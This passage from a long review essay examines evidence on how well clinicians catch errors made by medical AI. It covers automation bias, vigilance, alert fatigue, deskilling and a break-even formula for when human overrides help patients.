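### Why the results vary so much

The published figures from five of these experiments are detailed enough to calculate a catch rate and a false override rate.

| Task | Share of outputs that were wrong | Catch rate | False override rate |
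|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, least experienced readers | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Mammograms, most experienced readers | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Knee scans | 9% | 67% | Under 1% |
| Skin lesions | 21% | 44% | 30% |
| Primary-care cases | 52% | 50% | 16% |
| Intensive-care doses | 33% | 83% | 29% |

The rates are only roughly comparable. In the primary-care and intensive-care experiments, an error counted as caught if the clinician rejected it, whether or not she had a better answer. The false override rate for skin lesions includes many cases in which the dermatologist kept her original wrong answer.

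Part of the variation comes from how accurate clinicians are without AI. The dermatologists kept 86% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, compared with about 76% for the clinicians reading knee scans. But the dermatologists caught fewer of the AI's errors, because they had initially been right about only 51% of the lesions the AI got wrong.

This may also explain why experience protects clinicians in some experiments but not in others. Among Wang's clinicians, the model misled sports-medicine specialists on an average of 1.6 scans out of 200, trainees on 3.1, and orthopaedic doctors without sports-medicine training on 4.5. Without the model, the specialists were 96.5% accurate and the orthopaedic doctors 79.0%. In Küper's study, experienced dermatologists relied less on the AI than colleagues in their first five years, but were hardly more accurate without it. The advice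 changed both groups' accuracy by about the same small amount.

Less experienced clinicians can compensate by asking for help. In Festor's study, junior physicians stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than senior ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. They asked for a second opinion more often (70% compared with 28%), but that safeguard depends on a senior colleague being available.

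*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that automation bias also increases when an output is harder to verify independently. An intensive-care physician who has just chosen a dose can see at once that the AI's is many times larger, but a nurse who reads a plausible diagnosis for a fictional patient has no answer of their own to compare it with. In an exploratory analysis, Choudhury and colleagues found that participants' trust in right and wrong recommendations differed less for cases they considered difficult.

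The size of the error matters for the same reason. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of extreme doses may have inflated the share that physicians stopped. Wang's model made the kinds of mistakes a working image reader makes, often on scans where its own output was uncertain. Many more of Festor's physicians might have accepted a moderately wrong dose, but the experiment did not include one.

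A run of correct outputs might also make people less careful. Dratsch, Choudhury and Festor all began with correct or safe advice, but none compared this with a different order. Choudhury's results give little sign of a strong effect over a short run. After four correct recommendations, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the first wrong one, which is below the average for all wrong recommendations. But four cases are very few compared with months of reliable service.

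There is little evidence on time pressure, considering how heavily the FDA relies on it in its guidance on urgent decisions. Physicians in Festor's study had no time pressure and did well, but those in Qazi's study had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and still did worse with flawed advice. Choudhury and colleagues gave half of their participants 45 seconds per case and the other half no limit, and both groups accepted about half of the wrong recommendations. But the two groups read different cases, so this result does not rule out an effect of time pressure.

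Some of the problem may have little to do with automation. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, which they believed came from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both conditions. If clinicians are vulnerable to confident advice in general, teaching them to be suspicious of computers addresses only part of the problem.

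### What training and warnings achieve

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. These experiments come closest to testing whether such awareness helps.

Physicians in Qazi's trial still accepted some wrong outputs after 20 hours of AI training. Sánchez points out that this does not show the training was useless, because every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited only AI-trained physicians.

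*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings more directly, though with 175 university students rather than clinicians. The students classified images of fictitious tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. An AI made recommendations on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, always the ones with the same narrow split between the colours. Some students read beforehand that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, others that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy.

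Students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy followed its wrong advice increasingly often as the task went on. Those who had read about the 20% error rate did not, and by the second half of the AI-assisted samples they made significantly fewer errors than the students who had read nothing. The wording mattered less than the paper's summary implies, since students who read "20% wrong" and those who read "80% correct" did not differ significantly.

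Afterwards, the uninformed students estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and their estimate was closer than either informed group's, but they had still followed the AI's errors more than the others had. In a later experiment, Vicente and Matute found that, among people given a general warning, those who used the AI still made more errors than those who worked alone.

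Wang's interviews suggest that awareness has limited effect partly because clinicians can understand automation bias in general and still fail to recognise it in their own decisions. The researchers interviewed 20 of their clinicians after the test. All of them knew that the model made mistakes but denied that it had misled them, and one said that its mistakes "are obvious".

The Act does not specify whether awareness means knowing that the bias exists or recognising it in oneself. A manual or training course can tell clinicians that the bias exists, and Vicente and Matute's results suggest that even a short warning may help. To recognise the bias in herself, a clinician would need to learn which of the model's errors she had accepted, and even this may not be enough. Choudhury's participants learned after every case whether they had been right, and lost points when they were wrong, but accepted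 half of the wrong recommendations overall. Each case involved a different patient, so knowing that the last recommendation was wrong did not help them diagnose the next patient.

Bauer (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper mainly about how large a contractual penalty courts will enforce when a company promises human oversight. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, cites Wang's 45.5% as an example of the awareness duty "failing in exactly the way the provision anticipates and cannot prevent". This overstates the evidence. The percentage is high partly because the model had eliminated so many other errors, and it includes some ordinary changes of mind. Wang's study also had no group that used the model without warnings, so it cannot show how many errors the warnings prevented.

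The results are evidence against treating awareness as proof of effective oversight. Training clinicians and displaying the model's confidence are sensible steps, but the clinicians in Wang's study had both and still lost about ten percentage points of accuracy on the scans that the model got wrong. If Article 14 requires that people can actually catch a system's errors, a training certificate is weak evidence that they can. The provider or the hospital would need to count how many errors clinicians catch.

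### How far the results apply to hospitals

Most of these experiments used invented or altered outputs, which may be easier or harder to spot than the errors of a real product. Experiments with real software can also be unrepresentative if researchers choose unusual cases. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a commercial program to look for bulging arteries in the brain, but gave their nine radiologists only 20 scans, half of which contained at least one false alarm.

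Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they should be in a product a hospital has chosen to buy, so Sánchez warns against applying Dratsch's figures to routine screening. This difference could bias the results in either direction. Clinicians who see an AI fail on every third case have good reason to become suspicious, so they may follow rare errors more readily than the results suggest. But rare errors also give clinicians fewer chances to go wrong, and even if they catch few of them, the harm is limited when the errors are also minor.

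None of the participants was treating a real patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. A doctor with a real patient can ask another question, repeat a test or wait a day, and has much more reason to take care, but may also be rushed and interrupted. Festor's mock ward came closest to real conditions and had the highest catch rate, but its errors were also the most blatant and participants faced no time pressure, so realism may not explain the higher rate.

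The samples were also small. Wang's 8,000 decisions came from 40 people reading the same 200 scans, and Festor's result for unsafe doses rests on 76 decisions. Choudhury and colleagues recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not check professional licences. Most were nurses, and the experiment was not designed to test whether participants could have diagnosed the patients themselves.

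These weaknesses make it unwise to use any of the rates as an estimate for a particular hospital, but they cast much less doubt on the finding that clinicians accept some wrong outputs. That finding recurs with images, written cases and drug doses, among both specialists and nurses, and in people who had been trained or explicitly warned. The experiments also tested participants while they were fresh. Most lasted a single session, and even Wang's clinicians used the model for only one round of 200 scans, whereas a hospital expects its overseers to stay alert for years.

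## How alertness and skill change with long use

A clinician who uses a model for a year watches for rare errors, receives many false warnings, and may get less practice at the work the model does for her. Experiments that last an afternoon cannot show how these conditions affect her ability to catch errors. The evidence is fairly strong that people miss rare targets and dismiss frequent alerts, but researchers still disagree about whether clinicians lose skill.

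### Attention during a long watch

In Mackworth's clock experiments, volunteers watched a pointer for two hours and tried to detect its irregular jumps. The share they detected fell by about ten percentage points after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that most later studies have found a similar pattern.

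An observer may miss more signals because she has become worse at telling them from background events, or because she now wants stronger evidence before reporting one. Researchers distinguish the two by also counting false alarms. If detections and false alarms fall together, she has probably become more cautious. Hemmerich and colleagues describe recent studies in which growing caution and brief lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than a loss of sensitivity did.

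*A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes resource depletion as the predominant theory of why attention lapses. In this theory, monitoring is hard mental work that uses up a limited supply of attention, which people cannot continuously replenish. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* contrasts this with the mindlessness theory, which attributes lapses to boredom and low arousal. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes a third theory, mind-wandering, in which attention moves to unrelated thoughts instead of fading.

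These theories support different remedies. If monitoring exhausts a clinician's attention, she needs rest, but if it bores her, more varied work or a stronger incentive might help more. The prospect of a cash reward can reduce the decline, which suggests that motivation matters. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (Robison, Flores and Rudd, 2026) found that regular feedback can also help, though the effect depended on people's cognitive ability. Feedback is harder to provide in cancer screening, where it can take years to learn that a reader missed a cancer.

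The decline Mackworth measured happened within a single watch, and rest reduced it. His results therefore suggest that a nurse would go through a similar decline in each long session, not that she would become steadily less alert over a year. The rarity of the signals is a separate problem that rest does not solve.

### Missing what is rare

*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for a target that was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of trials. They missed 7%, 16% and 30% of the targets respectively. This task is more like reading a scan than Mackworth's was. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use signals that soon disappear, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on.

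Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether rarity affects radiologists at work. Over nine months they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of an American hospital's screening service, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of the cases. The service's 14 radiologists read about eight of the added cases each and together missed 30% of the cancers in them. Nine months after this part of the study ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

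The radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient would be called back because of their answers, so rarity was not the only difference between the two settings. They wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy women in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference was real, they may simply have required stronger evidence in the clinic, which is reasonable when almost every woman is healthy. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur and colleagues that fits this explanation. When abnormal cases were rarer, readers' confidence ratings changed, but their overall ability to distinguish normal from abnormal cases did not.

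### Why a more accurate model is harder to oversee

An overseer looks for the model's errors, and a better model makes fewer. Suppose a hospital's model produces 10,000 outputs a year and staff miss its errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed their targets. A model that is wrong 10% of the time makes 1,000 errors, of which staff miss 160 (16%). A model that is wrong 1% of the time makes 100 errors, of which they miss 30 (30%).

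Patients are much safer with the more accurate model, but the overseers' catch rate has fallen from 84% to 70%. The staff must also check about 143 outputs for every error they catch, compared with 12 before. This is only an illustration, because Wolfe's volunteers were looking for objects, not mistakes in a model's output. But it suggests that experiments in which 9% to 52% of the outputs were wrong may overstate the share of errors clinicians would catch in an accurate product. The remaining errors may also be subtler if developers have already fixed the obvious ones.

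The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper mainly about industrial plants. She observed that engineers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly. Citing Mackworth, she argued that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can copy down figures without taking them in.

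Bainbridge also pointed out that operators have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. They then need more skill than usual, but automation has reduced their practice. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most investment in training.

Her argument applies more to some clinical jobs than to others. A radiologist who reads every mammogram before looking at the software's marks still practises the whole task, while a nurse who waits for a sepsis alert is more like a plant operator.

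If software sorted mammograms by risk, cancers would be more common among the examinations it rated as high-risk, which might make readers more likely to find them. But any cancer it wrongly rated as low-risk would be among examinations that were almost all normal, and if the results from Evans and Wolfe apply, readers would be more likely to miss it.

### Alerts that are usually wrong

Hospitals use alerts so that staff do not have to watch every patient's data continuously. But if most alerts are false, staff have good reason to dismiss them. About 88% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts were false, so staff had to assess roughly eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right about 88% of the time, but would also have dismissed every true warning. The tendency to ignore alerts after receiving too many is known as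 alert fatigue.

Much of the research on overrides concerns conventional drug-safety alerts, which usually follow fixed rules. In 2018 Karen Nanji and colleagues published a study of three years of medication alerts at an American teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers judged about 60% of the overrides they assessed to be appropriate, but the figure was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts and only 2% for alerts that suggested a different drug because of the patient's kidney function. A high override rate can therefore mean that the alerts are poor, that clinicians are ignoring good advice, or both.

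Inappropriate overrides can harm patients. Also in 2018, Adrian Wong and colleagues reported on 2,448 medication alerts that doctors overrode in intensive care. They judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that primary care clinicians were about 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats, but their response to a newly introduced alert did not decline over time. This suggests that overload and repetition reduce acceptance more than a gradual loss of sensitivity over months does.

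Clinicians do not necessarily come to ignore warnings from AI models. In 2022 Katharine Henry and colleagues reported on a machine-learning system that warned of sepsis at five American hospitals over two years. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Rejecting a false alert is good oversight, so the other 62% were not all mistakes. We cannot calculate a false override rate without knowing how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

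Among patients with sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic ordered a median of 1.85 hours sooner than the others. This difference is adjusted for how ill the patients were, but clinicians may still have confirmed the clearest cases faster.

To limit alert fatigue, a hospital can require a higher risk score before the software sends an alert. This reduces false alarms, but the software will also miss more patients who are ill, and clinicians will have to notice them without a warning.

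### Whether unused skill fades

A clinician usually needs to be able to do at least part of a task herself to reject a wrong AI output. The best-known evidence that using AI might weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software marks suspicious areas on the live video. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

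Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from roughly three months before the introduction with those from three months afterwards. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the AI.

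The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. However, the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination as before. They found cancer in six examinations before AI was introduced and eight afterwards. The additional growths they missed may therefore have been mostly less dangerous ones, though the numbers are too small to rule out a change in how often doctors detected serious ones.

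Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the software and became less focused without it. But the centres also became much busier. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of similar length, mainly because Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme and the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that workload or other organisational changes could explain the decline. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead.

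Chance may also have contributed. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high rate tends to fall back toward the average even if nothing has changed.

With AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This was lower than their rate before the software arrived, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The result is puzzling because AI has raised detection by about eight percentage points on average in randomised trials. The study's data are consistent with at least two explanations. Workload or a change in patients may have lowered detection whether the software was on or off, or the doctors may have lost skill and the software made up for only part of the loss.

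Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". When software reliably finds polyps, they argue, doctors may spend less time practising that skill and concentrate on other things, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. This condition is essential for oversight because doctors need those skills to catch the software's errors. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

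Two other studies did not find a loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after it was removed. Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its rate before AI.

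Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian measure excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so there could have been a decline in finding very small adenomas that it would not show. Some of the less experienced doctors also did few examinations after the software was removed.

A Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely, because its doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, reports that a hospital installed the software in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The study compared 4,712 matched examinations over three years, and 53 doctors took part, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had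 been good at finding adenomas improved further.

This is evidence that switching between the two ways of working does not necessarily weaken unaided performance. However, the study was not randomised and took place at a single centre. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that the study team included developers of the software. Pedersen and colleagues add that over three years, doctors' ordinary learning could have hidden a harmful effect.

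These studies do not establish that AI makes experienced doctors less skilled, but they cannot rule out a loss of skill after longer use. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than a decade and found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. AI-assisted colonoscopy may preserve skills better than the accountants' work did, because the doctor still guides the camera and examines the bowel. A pathologist who stops looking at routine cells would get much less practice.

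Trainees face a different risk, because they might never learn to work without the software. The limited evidence from colonoscopy is encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared only six doctors, but those trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies than those trained without it.

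### What one clinician can monitor in a year

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, overseers must be able to monitor a system's operation and detect anomalies. A clinician can reasonably be expected to notice obvious malfunctions, such as when the software stops producing results, attaches them to the wrong patient or suddenly sends ten times as many alerts. A clinician who assesses each case herself can also report outputs that conflict with her assessment.

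A radiologist cannot be expected to notice most gradual changes in a model's accuracy. Suppose she reads 5,000 screening mammograms a year, and four women in every 1,000 have cancer. She will see 20 women with cancer, and software that misses one cancer in ten will miss two of them on average. If the software deteriorates and misses twice as many, the average rises to four. But software that had not deteriorated would still miss four or more in about one year out of seven by chance. Even if the radiologist learned of every miss, she could not reliably tell a worse model from bad luck. To detect the change, someone would have to pool results from many readers.

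With only two such cancers a year, she also gets very little practice at catching this kind of error and cannot estimate her own catch rate. No one can expect her to be equally alert for all 5,000 examinations. The hospital can help by limiting the length of reading sessions, scheduling breaks, reducing repeated alerts and making sure she keeps practising without the software.

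## When overruling the model helps patients

A clinician who overrules a model helps her patient if the model is wrong and her own decision is right, but introduces an error if the model is right. Whether her overrides help patients on balance depends on how often she does each and on how accurate the model is.

### The break-even point

Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, c the overseer's catch rate and f her false override rate. She fails to correct a share 1 − c of the model's errors, so p(1 − c) of all outputs stay wrong. She also replaces a share f of the correct outputs with wrong decisions, which adds (1 − p)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

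p(1 − c) + (1 − p)f

Without review the error rate would be p, so review reduces errors only if:

pc > (1 − p)f

The overseer must catch more errors than she introduces. The table shows what happens to 10,000 outputs when she catches 40% of the model's errors.

| Model's error rate | False override rate | Errors caught | Errors introduced | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 200 of 500 | 95 | 3.95% |
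| 5% | 3% | 200 of 500 | 285 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 1% | 40 of 100 | 99 | 1.59% |

The overseer in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but she does harm because the better model gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. She breaks even if she overrides 2.1% of correct outputs from the 5% model, but only 0.4%, or about one in 250, from the 1% model. Patients are still safer with the more accurate model, whether or not she reviews its outputs, but they would be safest if she left those outputs unchanged.

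In experiments, some groups of clinicians have made fewer errors than the AI alone, and others have made more. Those who used the knee-scan model had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with about 9% for the model alone, while the dermatologists who rated skin lesions had an error rate of about 35%, compared with 21% for their AI.

Overruling the system with citations that Chanda and colleagues tested also did more harm than good. Their counts imply that the system was wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or 12.5%. Physicians gave the right final answer in 31 of those 92, but they gave a wrong one in 67 of the 644 decisions in which the system was right. The physicians' final error rate was therefore 17.4%. They were much more accurate with the system than alone, but they would have made even fewer errors by copying its answers.

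An overseer can do better by choosing which cases to review. Suppose 400 of the 5% model's 500 errors fall among 1,000 difficult cases, and the other 100 among 9,000 easy ones. An overseer who catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs raises the error rate to 5.85% if she reviews everything. If she reviews only the difficult cases, she catches 160 errors and introduces 18, and the error rate falls to 3.58%. This works only if someone can tell in advance which cases are difficult, and if she performs no worse on them.

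### What a count of errors leaves out

Most importantly, the condition does not account for differences in how severe errors are. An overseer who stops a tenfold overdose but orders two unnecessary blood tests has introduced more errors than she caught, yet her patients are better off. We can include severity by multiplying each side of the condition by the average harm of the errors on that side. In the last row of the table, the overseer introduces 99 errors and catches 40, so her review still helps if the errors she catches would have done, on average, more than about two and a half times as much harm as the ones she introduces.

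This supports the American state laws that require a human to review insurers' denials but not their approvals. A reviewer who wrongly reverses a denial usually costs the insurer money, while one who catches a wrongful denial may save a patient from going without treatment. Cancer screening is less clear-cut, because an overseer can wrongly dismiss the software's correct warnings as well as its false ones, and a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary recall.

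Some severe errors are also hard for a reviewer to see. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) scored the advice of 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 100 cases based on questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Specialists had rated thousands of possible actions in these cases by how much harm each could do if wrongly taken or wrongly omitted. Depending on the system, the advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of severe errors were omissions. To catch an omission, a physician has to think of the missing test herself, because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

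The formula also treats the model's error rate as fixed. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, a commentary on trials of such systems, warns that performance can change from one site to another and that software can repeat the same error in many patients. Suppose a faulty update raises a model's error rate from 1% to 10%. The overseer in the last row of the table would then catch 400 errors for every 90 she introduced, so review that did slight harm in normal times would become valuable. Some hospitals might accept that harm in order to be protected if the error rate rises, though they could also look for such a change by analysing results across many patients.

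Finally, many clinical decisions have no single right answer, and review takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. A hospital could therefore satisfy the formula and still use its doctors badly.

### Clinicians who rely on AI too little

Overseers introduce errors mainly by rejecting good advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 227 radiologists and a chest X-ray model from 2019, so the results describe older software. The radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from the X-ray alone or with the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

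The model was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but its predictions did not improve their performance on average. Participants moved their estimates towards the model's, and their performance improved when the model was very confident but got worse when it was uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that fit this pattern. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist thinks the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 4 before she looks at an X-ray, and a shadow on it multiplies them by four, to even odds. The software detects the same shadow and reports pneumonia. If she multiplies by four again, she puts the probability at 80%, although she has learned almost nothing new from the software.

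According to their analysis, giving the model too little weight would reduce its benefit but could not make it harmful, whereas counting the same evidence twice can. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, hospitals should leave most cases to either a radiologist alone or the model alone, and should rarely give a radiologist the model's advice.

Physicians also gained little from an early language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of two percentage points could easily have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

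The physicians used the model, at least in the 22 of 25 cases for which Goh and colleagues had transcripts. But 29 of the 50 participants normally used language models less than once a month or never, while the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone. GPT-4's score came from three attempts at only six cases. The trial shows that access to a good model was not enough to help these physicians, but it is weaker evidence of how much better the model was.

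The broadest evidence is from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, many of them outside medicine. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

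People and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 on average when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one of the experiments, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, overseers are least able to choose between the AI's answers and their own on the tasks where the AI has the largest advantage.

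These experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that most did not tell participants whether their decisions had been right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in studies that gave such feedback, but other differences between the studies could explain this.

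### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Physicians have gained more from AI in recent trials, but most results still give little sign that physicians improve on the model. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two follow-ups to the GPT-4 trial. In 2025 Goh and colleagues found that physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions about managing patients than those without it, but took longer and did not outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2026 Everett and colleagues tested 70 physicians. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*, the physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% if they saw the AI's opinion before forming their own, and 82% if they saw it afterwards. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either assisted group.

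Wu and colleagues ran a larger trial with a much newer model, GPT-5.4. Each of 101 American generalist physicians wrote management plans for six cases, two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. Their plans were better with AI, but still scored below those of leading models working alone. Some physicians never used the AI, and those who did averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages with it. The transcripts show that the model often suggested appropriate actions that the physicians left out of their plans.

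The scoring may exaggerate this failure. An automated grader compared each plan with the specialists' list and often counted an action as missing if the physician had only implied it. A generalist who would obviously arrange a follow-up visit could lose points for not mentioning it. But the grader treated the models' plans the same way.

Smaller studies confirm that AI helps physicians. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed 50.5% of the relevant guideline recommendations at first and 70.0% after reading an AI's suggestions, and they made very few harmful changes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. These comparisons do not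 show whether the physician makes the AI safer. Strong and colleagues found that 76 of 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported a benefit, but a separate analysis of 52 clinical studies found that clinician-AI pairs seldom outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone.

### The argument against mandatory review

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in the medical journal JAMA that human review is likely to make some care worse. Their essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, claims that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic diseases. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and physicians who depend on it lose skill. They also cite evidence, including Vaccaro's meta-analysis,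 that people tend to worsen the results of a model that is better than they are.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes studies in which AI outperformed physicians. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those whose physicians adjusted it. The essay attributes the poor results of human review partly to algorithm aversion, which is especially strong among highly trained experts.

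Emanuel and his co-authors acknowledge that most of this evidence comes from simulations. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs the company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. The paper's prediction that physicians will lose skill is also uncertain, given the mixed results from colonoscopy.

A more serious problem is that review can help even when the model is better than the reviewer on average, as it did with the knee scans. The reviewer only needs to be right more often than the model in the cases where she overrules it.

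Overruling a model is less likely to help patients as the model improves. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, an overseer who catches 40% of its errors can reject up to one correct output in 47 before causing more errors than they prevent. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is one in 250. In the experiments on wrong advice, most groups of clinicians rejected between 16% and 30% of correct outputs, and only those reading knee scans came close to the one-in-250 limit. Unless reviewers become much more selective, mandatory case-by-case review will probably increase errors on some tasks.

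Some policymakers already want to abandon human review. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill from the Cicero Institute, an American policy group, that would let states license companies to diagnose and treat patients with AI, without a person supervising each case. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa. Under the bill, a company would move from a provisional to a full licence once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". This is the wrong test for deciding whether to remove the reviewer, because it compares the AI with a person working alone, and an AI that passes could still be safer with someone checking it.

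The law professor Nicholson Price also thinks that current policy relies too much on clinicians to review each recommendation. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that he urges policymakers to reduce clinicians' role in oversight. The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

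### Whether people and models make different mistakes

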